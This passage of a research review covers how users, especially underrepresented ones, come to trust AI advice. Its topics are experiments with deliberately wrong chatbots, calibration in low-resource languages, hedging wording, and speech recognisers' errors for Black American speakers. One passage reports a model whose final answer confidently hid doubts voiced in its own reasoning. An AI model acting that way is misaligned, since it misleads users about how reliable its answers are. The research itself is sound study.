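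Experiment 4 compared chatbots with people as advisers. The 386 participants were American adults from Prolific who spoke English as a first language, and some of them played the adviser. The chatbot now ran on GPT-5. Advisers were right on either all or half of the first four questions, and everyone who received advice got feedback. Participants' final answers matched the chatbot's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

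A good record increased trust in the chatbot more than in human advisers. On the fifth question, 90% of participants switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants also rated the always-right chatbot as more reliable than the always-right people (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7), although both had given the same number of right answers.

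The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Weak explanations may have cancelled the trust advisers earned by being right. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a nurse or an extension agent who knows the subject.

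On the fifth question, the human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot, but their arguments helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They persuaded 65% of participants when right and 33% when wrong. The chatbot persuaded 78% when right and 63% when wrong, a smaller gap that was not quite statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the chatbot's gap was really smaller than the human one.

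### Why trust starts high

The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when errors become visible. In Experiment 4, when an adviser disagreed with participants on the first question, 83% switched to the chatbot's answer but only 50% to a human's. Four conversations later, the switching rate for the always-right chatbot had reached only 90%. In Experiment 2, reliance did not change systematically from question to question.

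Trust can also grow somewhat. The 83% is inflated because the first answers of always-right advisers were all true, and true answers are easier to defend. In a fairer comparison, where the adviser argued for the truth half the time in both cases, the chatbot's success rose from 74% before it had a track record to 90% after a perfect one. The jump from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3 also suggests that trust can grow.

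In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Wharton researcher Steven Shaw offers a reason why trust in chatbots starts high. Human experts hesitate, qualify their advice and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts listeners to evaluate what they hear. Chatbots give few such signs. Someone who knows nothing else about an adviser may take a lack of visible doubt as evidence of knowledge.

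People who are unsure of a subject are easier to sway. Pooling conversations from all four experiments, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would persuade people whose answer was initially right 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. True and false arguments worked about equally well at 50% confidence, but at 90% confidence true arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often.

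However, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability scored better on questions in those subjects but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

People can sometimes learn to distrust bad advisers without feedback. In a 2000 experiment that the researchers cite, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the dates of historical events with numerical advice. Participants learned to discount poor advisers even though they never saw the true dates, perhaps because an absurd guess, such as 1450 for the American constitution, reveals ignorance. A choice between two answers has no option that absurd, and a fluent chatbot can make an implausible answer sound reasonable. Participants in Experiment 2 also could not judge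 the chatbot by whether it agreed with them, because it agreed on exactly half of the first four questions and half of their own answers were wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The students had to choose an answer, but people outside a laboratory can also admit that they don't know and ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants, mostly in the United States, answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer, and they got no feedback.

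The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably get them wrong. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did, but participants did not know this. In effect, every participant became a user whose questions were missing from the training data. Stronger models often answered correctly about the better-known films, but in July 2026 GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed on the least-known detail, the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy. Their answers were a scooter, public transport and the wrong model of Toyota.

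Participants could ask for the AI's answer in Studies 1a to 3, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
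| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 812 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 843 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 853 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

News coverage combined the most striking figures from different groups of people. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are correct. The fall in "I don't know" answers is from Study 1b, which had the largest drop of the five studies. The fall in accuracy is from the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4 combined, and the rise in confidence is from the unpaid groups in Study 2, the only study that measured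 confidence.

In the unpaid groups of Study 3, participants answered about 40% of the questions wrong without AI and about 87% wrong with it. Most of these extra errors replaced an "I don't know", but the fall in accuracy means that many replaced an answer that would have been right.

Payment made participants in Study 3 more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The stakes were small. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they did not test whether people react the same way to an AI that is usually right.

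AI advice may also raise people's confidence in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants to plan events such as a camping trip. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive ChatGPT's advice became more confident in both the AI and their own planning, even though the researchers had removed a key step from each of ChatGPT's plans. Participants who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check it thoroughly and missed key information.

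A chatbot that never says "I don't know" could harm underrepresented users more than its wrong answer to any single question. A farmer who knows she can't identify a pest has a reason to ask a neighbour or an extension agent. If a chatbot names the pest for her, she may not ask, even if the neighbour has seen it before and the chatbot's training data barely mention it.

### How much feedback can repair

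Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested feedback and payment together. In one experiment, 450 online participants solved reasoning problems with an optional chatbot that was secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. About half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, the share who rejected its wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% with feedback and payment. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

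Still, most people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it. Participants who received feedback and payment solved 46% of problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment. Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

### Which underrepresented users find out

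None of these experiments recruited underrepresented users. The first three chatbot experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth used Americans whose first language was English. Any conclusions about other people are inferences from how feedback worked in these groups.

Quick, clear feedback led people to lower their trust in a chatbot that was always wrong. Someone whose speech a system mishears can see the wrong words on the screen at once, and should be able to lower their trust accordingly. So should a listener who gets bad song suggestions. Farmers and patients often get feedback late or not at all, so they are closer to the groups without feedback, whose trust in the chatbot did not fall after four errors in a row.

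Speakers of a language with little training data notice a chatbot's clumsy grammar immediately, but they may not notice a wrong fact about a medicine. Kim and colleagues argue that people who cannot check whether a system is correct judge it by what they can observe, including how it communicates. Clumsy grammar could then serve as a rough warning of factual errors. If a model's command of the language improves faster than its knowledge of the places where people speak it, users will lose that warning while the wrong facts remain.

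Local knowledge gives some protection against bad advice. An experienced farmer who is sure about her own soil resembles the participants who were confident and right, and would be harder to mislead than a beginner. But a chatbot could still persuade many people like her. Experiment 2 also suggests that she might reject its advice about her soil but still trust its advice about a new pesticide.

She might change her mind about the chatbot if someone with authority confirmed its errors. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the correct answer, and nobody doubted it. A nurse or extension agent could check a sample of a chatbot's past answers and tell users which were wrong. This would take less of the expert's time than answering every hard question, but none of these experiments tested the approach. The expert would have to report errors separately for each subject, because a single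 score based mostly on common questions would look good, and a good record made the chatbot's wrong answer so persuasive in Experiment 3.

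## Answers in languages with little training data

People who write to a chatbot in Yoruba, Amharic or Swahili get more wrong answers than English speakers do. Researchers call these low-resource languages because developers can find little text in them to train on. The errors are unintentional, unlike those in the previous section's experiments, where researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for wrong answers.

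### Calibration in more than 100 languages

Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) found in *Confidently Wrong* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did markedly worse in lower-resource languages and expressed exaggerated confidence in every language they tested.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, extended the comparison to more than 100 languages and eight families of language models. They used multiple-choice questions translated by people rather than software, and measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option. On a test in 15 languages, the calibration error of Meta's LLaMA3 was 4.6 percentage points in English and averaged 23.1 points in the other languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in every language.

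The calibration gap between English and other languages seems to depend on training data. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had a calibration error 5.5 points higher outside English. For its successor Qwen3, trained on twice as much text in 119 languages, the difference was 1.6 points.

On multiple-choice questions, LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident in languages other than English. Aya, a family of models built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language tested, with an average confidence of 77% when about 49% of its answers were right. But people rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. When LLaMA3 had to write out solutions to maths problems in Bengali, it got 18% right, and its calibration error was 66 points by one measure of confidence. With so few correct answers, an error that large is possible only if the model was heavily overconfident.

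A model that gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones could at least flag doubtful answers. Grimbly measured this ranking in 16 African languages. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages. Chance would be 50%. The models could answer 7.6% of questions in an African language without exceeding their English error rate. With perfect ranking, they could have answered 51%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%.

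Models also rank their answers badly on the hardest English questions, and a question that is easy in English may be hard for a model in Wolof. Grimbly therefore could not tell whether confidence is a weaker signal in the African languages or the questions are harder for the models there, but a Wolof speaker gets unreliable confidence either way.

### How instruction tuning raises confidence

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to instruction tuning, a late stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

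Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Base models are often fairly well calibrated, because predicting well means giving each word a probability close to how often it really comes next. Developers then tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers, mostly in English and other well-resourced languages. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the example's answer, which is 0.11 at 90%, 0.01 at 99% and zero only at 100%. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to concentrate its probability on one answer, even after that answer is the most probable.

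A model uses largely the same parameters for every language, so a tendency to concentrate probability can spread to languages absent from the tuning data. Knowledge spreads less easily, since English examples teach a model little about answering questions in Yoruba. In Huang and colleagues' test on Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change.

Researchers tuned three small open models and tested them on the same questions in 42 languages. The table shows averages for one set of tuning examples, with and without a remedy called label smoothing.

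| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after tuning | Accuracy with label smoothing | Calibration error before tuning | Calibration error after tuning | Calibration error with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

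Gemma2-2B shows the effect most clearly. Tuning raised its accuracy by less than 5 points, but its calibration error rose to 0.317. This implies that its average confidence was about 69%, while 37% of its answers were right. The other two models changed less. On a harder test in 29 languages, accuracy rose more for all three models, and Mistral-7B's calibration error fell slightly after tuning. Overconfidence after tuning is therefore common but not inevitable, and its size varies widely between models.

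The reason tuning has this effect is less certain than the effect itself. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a model stays accurate and calibrated on unfamiliar data when its internal representations of different inputs are varied, and evidence that tuning reduces this variety. They did not test this explanation directly.

### Repairing the scores

Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns from. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 100% on the example's answer $y$ and 0% on everything else. Smoothing moves a small share $\beta$ of the probability from the example's answer and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible answers, so that the target for answer $k$ becomes

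$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the example's answer and 0 for the others. With four possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 92.5% for the example's answer and 2.5% for each of the others. Under ordinary training, raising the answer's probability from 92.5% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.08 to 0.01. With smoothing, the same move raises the penalty from 0.35 to 0.44, so the model has no reason to become surer than 92.5%.

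Smoothing lowered the average calibration error of every model in the study, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Larger amounts of smoothing sometimes reduced accuracy. The method required no examples in low-resource languages, which makes it easier for developers to adopt.

Zhou and colleagues found a way to improve calibration without further training. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and they computed its confidence at each one. Calibration in English kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse, perhaps because English-dominated training shapes the final layers most. Averaging the confidence from the better layers for each language cut LLaMA3's calibration error from 22.4 to 6.0 points. However, finding those layers requires test questions with known answers in each language.

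Recalibration can make a model's confidence figures more accurate without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly recalibrated the models separately for each African language and cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions they could answer at the English error rate stayed at about 7.5%. Recalibration lowered all the confidence figures and left the answers in the same order of confidence, so the doubtful ones were no easier to find.

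### What changes when the model reasons in English

Uncertainty estimates may rank answers more accurately if the model reasons in English. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, including low-resource ones, using models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially and the gap with high-resource languages closed. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models understand low-resource languages fairly well and that the problems arise when the models write in them.

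Grimbly's results are less encouraging. Machine-translating the African questions into English closed only about a quarter of the gap in ranking between questions of equal English difficulty. The models in that test chose an option without reasoning first, so they couldn't benefit from thinking in English. Translation software also makes mistakes in these languages, and a model can't recover meaning lost in translation. The two studies are compatible if the benefit comes more from thinking in English than from reading the question in English, but neither tested that.

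Reasoning in English has drawbacks for the user. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that when models reason in the user's own language, their reasoning is easier to read and oversee and might win more trust, but their answers are less accurate. A Hausa speaker may have to choose between a more accurate answer and reasoning she can check. English may also be the wrong choice for local questions, such as those about a regional crop or a local clinic. In *MlingConf*, Xue, Wang and colleagues found that English gave the best confidence estimates on general questions, but that the local language did better on questions tied to its own setting.

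### Sounding certain while wrong

Most users never see a probability, so they judge a model's confidence by its wording. The most detailed study of this wording in several languages is *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), which covers English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers note that none of these is a low-resource language.

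The researchers first gave 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Models rarely express confidence unless asked, so each prompt contained ten example answers, five with phrases of certainty and five with phrases of doubt. Crowdworkers in each language had supplied the phrases. Three annotators per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's answers sounded, and programs trained on their ratings sorted the Llama answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty.

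The overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o it was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the five languages. For the Llama models, strong wording was almost no guide to whether an answer was correct. In German, the larger model got about 66% of all its answers wrong, and 66% of its strongly worded ones.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, who reported advanced proficiency. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each participant saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, 30 in English and 30 in the other language. With each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply ("I think it's...") and not its answer, so they had only the wording to judge it by. They then chose either to rely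 on the AI or to look up the answer themselves.

Overreliance risk is the chance that someone follows a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The researchers estimate it by multiplying the overconfidence rate by the share of people who relied on strong wording.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
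| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama-3.1-70B | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 23% | 41% | 42% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese than in English, but this may not make its Japanese answers safer. It used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, while 96% of its English answers had moderate or strong ones. Yet participants relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Linguists have long observed that Japanese speakers hedge more out of habit, which makes a hedge a poor sign of doubt, and the participants seem to have allowed for this. In French and German, reliance on weak and moderate phrases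 did not differ significantly from English.

The risk figures are rough because they combine errors on exam questions with reliance on geography trivia, and assume that people follow wrong answers as readily as right ones. Participants did not see the answers, and might have rejected an absurd capital city if they had. On the other hand, the models expressed doubt only because the researchers prompted them to. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that people rely more on answers with no phrase of certainty or doubt than on strongly worded ones. A chatbot that states a wrong fact in Swahili without such a phrase may therefore sound as sure as one that says it is certain.

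### Hedging as a remedy

If plain answers sound certain, the model could hedge instead. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. When replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer wrong replies. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. If such a small change in wording matters in English, designers can't assume that a hedge will work in another language. Microsoft now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing on a system's actual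 users.

Newer tests show how expressions of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, varied how finely an AI displayed its uncertainty. Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect its errors. Showing uncertainty for relations between parts of an answer didn't make people agree more often, but it made them less likely to click links or search the web. Some of them may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which medium expressions of uncertainty raised trust. Hedging can make a system seem more honest, but this is a benefit only if the system hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

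Models do not yet express their confidence reliably. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that hedging words were better calibrated than stated percentages or the model's internal probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross tested 23 open models in seven languages and got more mixed results. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities were best calibrated, followed by hedging words and then stated percentages. On open questions, hedging words were better calibrated than internal probabilities, but their calibration error was still 0.49. Calibration was best in English overall, and it still differed by language after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

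Poor ranking makes hedging even harder in low-resource languages. If a designer wanted unhedged answers in an African language to be as reliable, on average, as the model's English answers, the model would have to hedge about 92 of every 100 answers, by Grimbly's figures. Users would see hedges on right and wrong answers alike and would probably learn to ignore them, much as the bilingual participants discounted routine hedges in Japanese. Hedging less often would leave more wrong answers sounding certain.

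### Whether a hedge survives translation

A model's final answer can omit doubts that appear in its reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose written reasoning showed doubt about the wording of a Swahili question and considered other readings. Its final answer confidently presented one solution and did not mention the doubt. A user who reads only the answer would have no reason to rephrase the question, although she is the person best placed to clarify it.

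Even when a hedge reaches users, they may read it as stronger or weaker than the designer intended. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi to give a lower and an upper limit for how sure the AI seemed in each of 80 hedged answers in their language. On average, English speakers gave a range of 39% to 61%, and Hindi speakers, whose ranges were the widest, gave 39% to 68%. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident. If a developer translates a strong English warning into Hindi, users may take it as a mild one.

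These differences are not all due to the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases in each language, and native speakers did not check all of them beforehand, so some may have been stronger or weaker than their English counterparts. Only 7 to 10 people judged each language. The Japanese results also show that how confident a phrase sounds to people does not determine how much they rely on it. Japanese speakers in this study thought that certain-sounding phrases showed less confidence, yet Japanese speakers in Rathi and colleagues' experiment relied on such phrases more.

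Terranova and colleagues describe all seven of their languages as high-resource. Hindi comes closest to an exception, since Zhou and colleagues found its calibration worse than that of their high-resource group. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much speakers of low-resource languages trust or rely on a model's answers as its expressed certainty varies. Grimbly tested only models, as did Zhou and colleagues. Rathi and colleagues, like Terranova and colleagues, chose languages for which they could easily find crowdworkers, so the languages that models handle worst are also the hardest to study this way. The reliance task would be easy to adapt to a language such as Yoruba. It needs a few dozen bilingual speakers and a list of phrases that people use to express doubt in that language, but researchers would probably have to recruit the speakers in person.

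## Speech assistants that mishear Black American speakers

An experiment with voice assistants (programs such as Siri and Alexa) gave well-represented and underrepresented users the same errors and compared their reactions. The underrepresented users were Black Americans, many of whom speak African American English, a variety of English with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an estimate that this variety makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. Common quality filters also remove text in this variety more often than text in mainstream American English.

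### The gap in recognition

An assistant first has to turn speech into text. The usual measure of how well it does so is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number the person said.

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and in fewer than 2% of the white speakers'.

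The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it mainly to how the systems process sound, not to vocabulary or grammar. Recording conditions may also have contributed. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, the white speakers' interviews came from California and the Black speakers' from a separate collection of African American speech. Koenecke and colleagues matched speakers by age and gender, but not by region.

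*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using people from one region who read the same word list in consistent recording conditions. The table shows the word error rates.

| Recogniser | African American speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| Google | 26% | 16% |
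| IBM | 21% | 21% |
| Mean | 20% | 15% |

There were only four speakers in each group, and the tests date from 2022. These figures therefore can't show how well current products work.

Newer studies suggest that larger models alone won't close the gap. Mojarad and Tang tested five open models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while dropping the last consonant of a word such as "test" mainly harmed recognition of that word. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors linked to each feature. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. The gap between standard accents and the worst-recognised accent narrowed significantly on only two of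 eight datasets.

Neither study compared Black and white Americans. Mojarad and Tang included no white speakers, and their models were small by current standards. Metzger and colleagues mostly tested people who had learned English as a second language. The gap between Black and white speakers reported in 2020 probably still exists, but its present size in commercial assistants is uncertain.

### Two reactions to the same errors

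In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans to study whether a voice assistant's errors affect Black users the way microaggressions do. Microaggressions are small everyday slights, often unintended, that convey disrespect for someone's group. Repeatedly asking a person to say something again can be one.

The researchers recruited participants through Craigslist pages for Atlanta, Chicago, Houston, New York and Washington. Participants were 26 years old on average and used voice technology at least several times a week. In a video call, each made a fixed series of requests to what they believed was a new assistant, ready for market. A researcher was actually playing prepared replies in a synthetic voice. Because no speech recogniser was involved, a participant's accent could not affect the number of errors.

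Wenzel and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to an assistant that made five errors in 14 replies (35.7%), and the other half to an assistant that made one error in 14 (7.1%). The high-error assistant failed to understand requests for the weather, a restaurant and a Grammy winner. It also played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

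The researchers based the higher error rate on Koenecke and colleagues' figure for Black speakers. The match is loose because that figure is a rate per word and the experiment's is a rate per reply, and one misheard word can ruin a request or make no difference to it. The researchers meant the lower rate to represent an ideal product, but kept one error because people in pilot tests doubted that a faultless assistant was real.

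Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt each of 60 emotions and how self-conscious they were. They also completed scales of individual self-esteem and of collective self-esteem, which is how people feel about the social groups they belong to. Finally, they rated the assistant.

| Participants | Rating of the assistant after one error | Rating after five errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
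| Black | 5.30 | 4.46 | −0.84 (p < 0.01) |
| White | 4.77 | 5.06 | +0.29 (p = 0.20) |

The drop among Black participants was nearly one standard deviation. Black participants who encountered five errors were also more self-conscious, had fewer positive feelings and scored lower on both kinds of self-esteem than those who encountered one. White participants' scores differed little between the two versions on most measures. Their individual self-esteem was lower after five errors, but the effect was significantly smaller than among Black participants.

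Black participants also rated the nearly faultless assistant higher than white participants did. People who are used to being misheard may appreciate an assistant that understands them, but the experiment did not test this.

Unlike most wrong advice, these errors were obvious as soon as they happened. Yet white participants thought no worse of an assistant that failed on more than a third of their requests. Seeing an error therefore does not always lower a user's opinion of the system. The experiment measured participants' opinions after one short session, but not their reliance on the assistant or whether they would have used it again.

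### Whom users blame

The diary study *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) shows how users explain such errors in daily life. Thirty African Americans, all native English speakers, recorded their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. The researchers chose people who had said in a screening survey that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so the results can't show how common that belief is.

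Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said it wasn't designed for accents and slang, and six said it didn't understand their speech patterns. Five blamed the way they had spoken. One participant described the technology as "made for the standard middle-aged white American". When errors occurred, 23 of the 30 felt frustrated and 15 felt angry.

Twenty-eight participants had changed the way they spoke to get better results. One spoke very clearly and avoided his usual slang. Another noticed that results changed when she dropped her dialect. Twenty were bothered by having to adapt, and five felt self-conscious about it.

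Error counts miss the effort speakers make to be understood. If someone repeats a request in a different accent and the assistant gets it right, a usage log may show a success. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects. A participant from the Gulf Coast described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Of the 86 participants in Atlanta, most of them Black, 58% said they changed how they spoke when a system failed to recognise them, and 87% said they repeated themselves.

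Speakers also sometimes notice a mishearing only after it has done harm. One diary participant's phone called the wrong person without confirming the name, and another's dictated message conveyed the opposite of what he meant. When an assistant mishears a question, as can happen to the Indian health workers discussed later, its answer may sound sensible, and the user may not realise that it answers a different question. If an employer or clinic transcribes their speech, speakers may never see the errors.

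### Exclusion or simply more errors

Black users react more strongly, perhaps because they read an error as a sign that the product was not made for people like them, or perhaps because they have met more errors and lost patience.

Both groups experienced the same five errors during the experiment, so the number of errors in that session cannot explain why they reacted differently. But Wenzel and colleagues did not measure how often participants' own assistants had misheard them. Black participants had probably experienced more errors before the experiment, and five more may have confirmed what they expected. In the betting game, too, a participant's history predicted the next bet far better than the confidence figure alone.

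A longer history of errors could explain the lower product ratings, but it is less obvious why that history would make people more self-conscious or lower their regard for the groups they belong to. The exclusion explanation fits those effects better, although the collective self-esteem scale asked about social groups in general, not only race. The assistant also had a voice that listeners tend to identify as a white woman's, and Wenzel and colleagues suggest varying the voice in later experiments to test whether it matters.

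The diary study gives direct evidence that some users, but not all, see errors as exclusion. Of the 28 participants who answered the question, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, and 9 disagreed, 8 of them strongly. When asked which personal attributes came to mind when errors occurred, only six of the 30 participants mentioned race, and six mentioned where they lived, even though the group had been selected for linking errors to their own speech. The study had no white participants, and Mengesha and colleagues note that some problems, such as calls to the wrong contact, may be equally common for everyone.

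Liang and Wassink also found that 44% of Atlanta participants and 53% of Gulf Coast participants reported that voice technology failed to take account of their culture, ethnicity or race. But Gulf Coast participants were less likely to say they stopped using the technology when it failed (36% compared with 48%), so feeling excluded doesn't determine whether people give up on a product. The survey did not measure how often each person was misheard, so it cannot separate the two explanations either.

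Both explanations are probably partly right, because users can take the number of errors as a sign of exclusion. A white user who is misheard can reasonably treat it as a glitch, but a Black user who knows that recognisers make more errors for Black speakers has reason to expect the next request to fail too. On this view, Black users' stronger reaction is partly a sound prediction of how well the product will work for them.

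An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some participants errors with an obvious outside cause, such as a dropped connection. If Black participants react to what an error implies about the product, their ratings should fall less after these errors than after other errors. If they react only to the number of errors, the cause should make little difference.

### Taking responsibility for an error

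In three of the five errors in the high-error version, the assistant said it had not understood. Declining to answer may be the safe choice for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but when a voice assistant says "I didn't understand what you said," it can sound like a criticism of the user's speech. The experiment mixed these replies with wrong actions, so it can't show which did more harm.

Better-worded error messages may help. Wenzel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cuadra and colleagues, in which people responded better when an assistant acknowledged its mistake and tried to fix it than when it only said "Sorry, I didn't get that". That study did not examine race. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that assistants could also admit that they recognise some groups' speech less well. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024), based on interviews with 16 multicultural users,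 likewise suggests directing blame away from the user.

Many users know the technology is at fault, but this doesn't always protect them from self-doubt. A Navajo speaker in Liang and Wassink's survey said she always wondered what she was doing wrong, even though "it's really not your fault". An Atlanta participant felt "inadequate speaking my own first language". An apology doesn't make the next request any less likely to fail.

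Making speech recognition more accurate requires recordings of the people it now mishears. Mengesha and colleagues call for more varied training data and for models that adapt to each user's speech. In Atlanta, 62% of participants were willing to provide voice samples, and another 31% said they might be. One of them, whom the errors had left feeling "embarrassed, sad, and defeated," agreed to help but thought she should be paid.

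## Recommender systems and users with minority tastes

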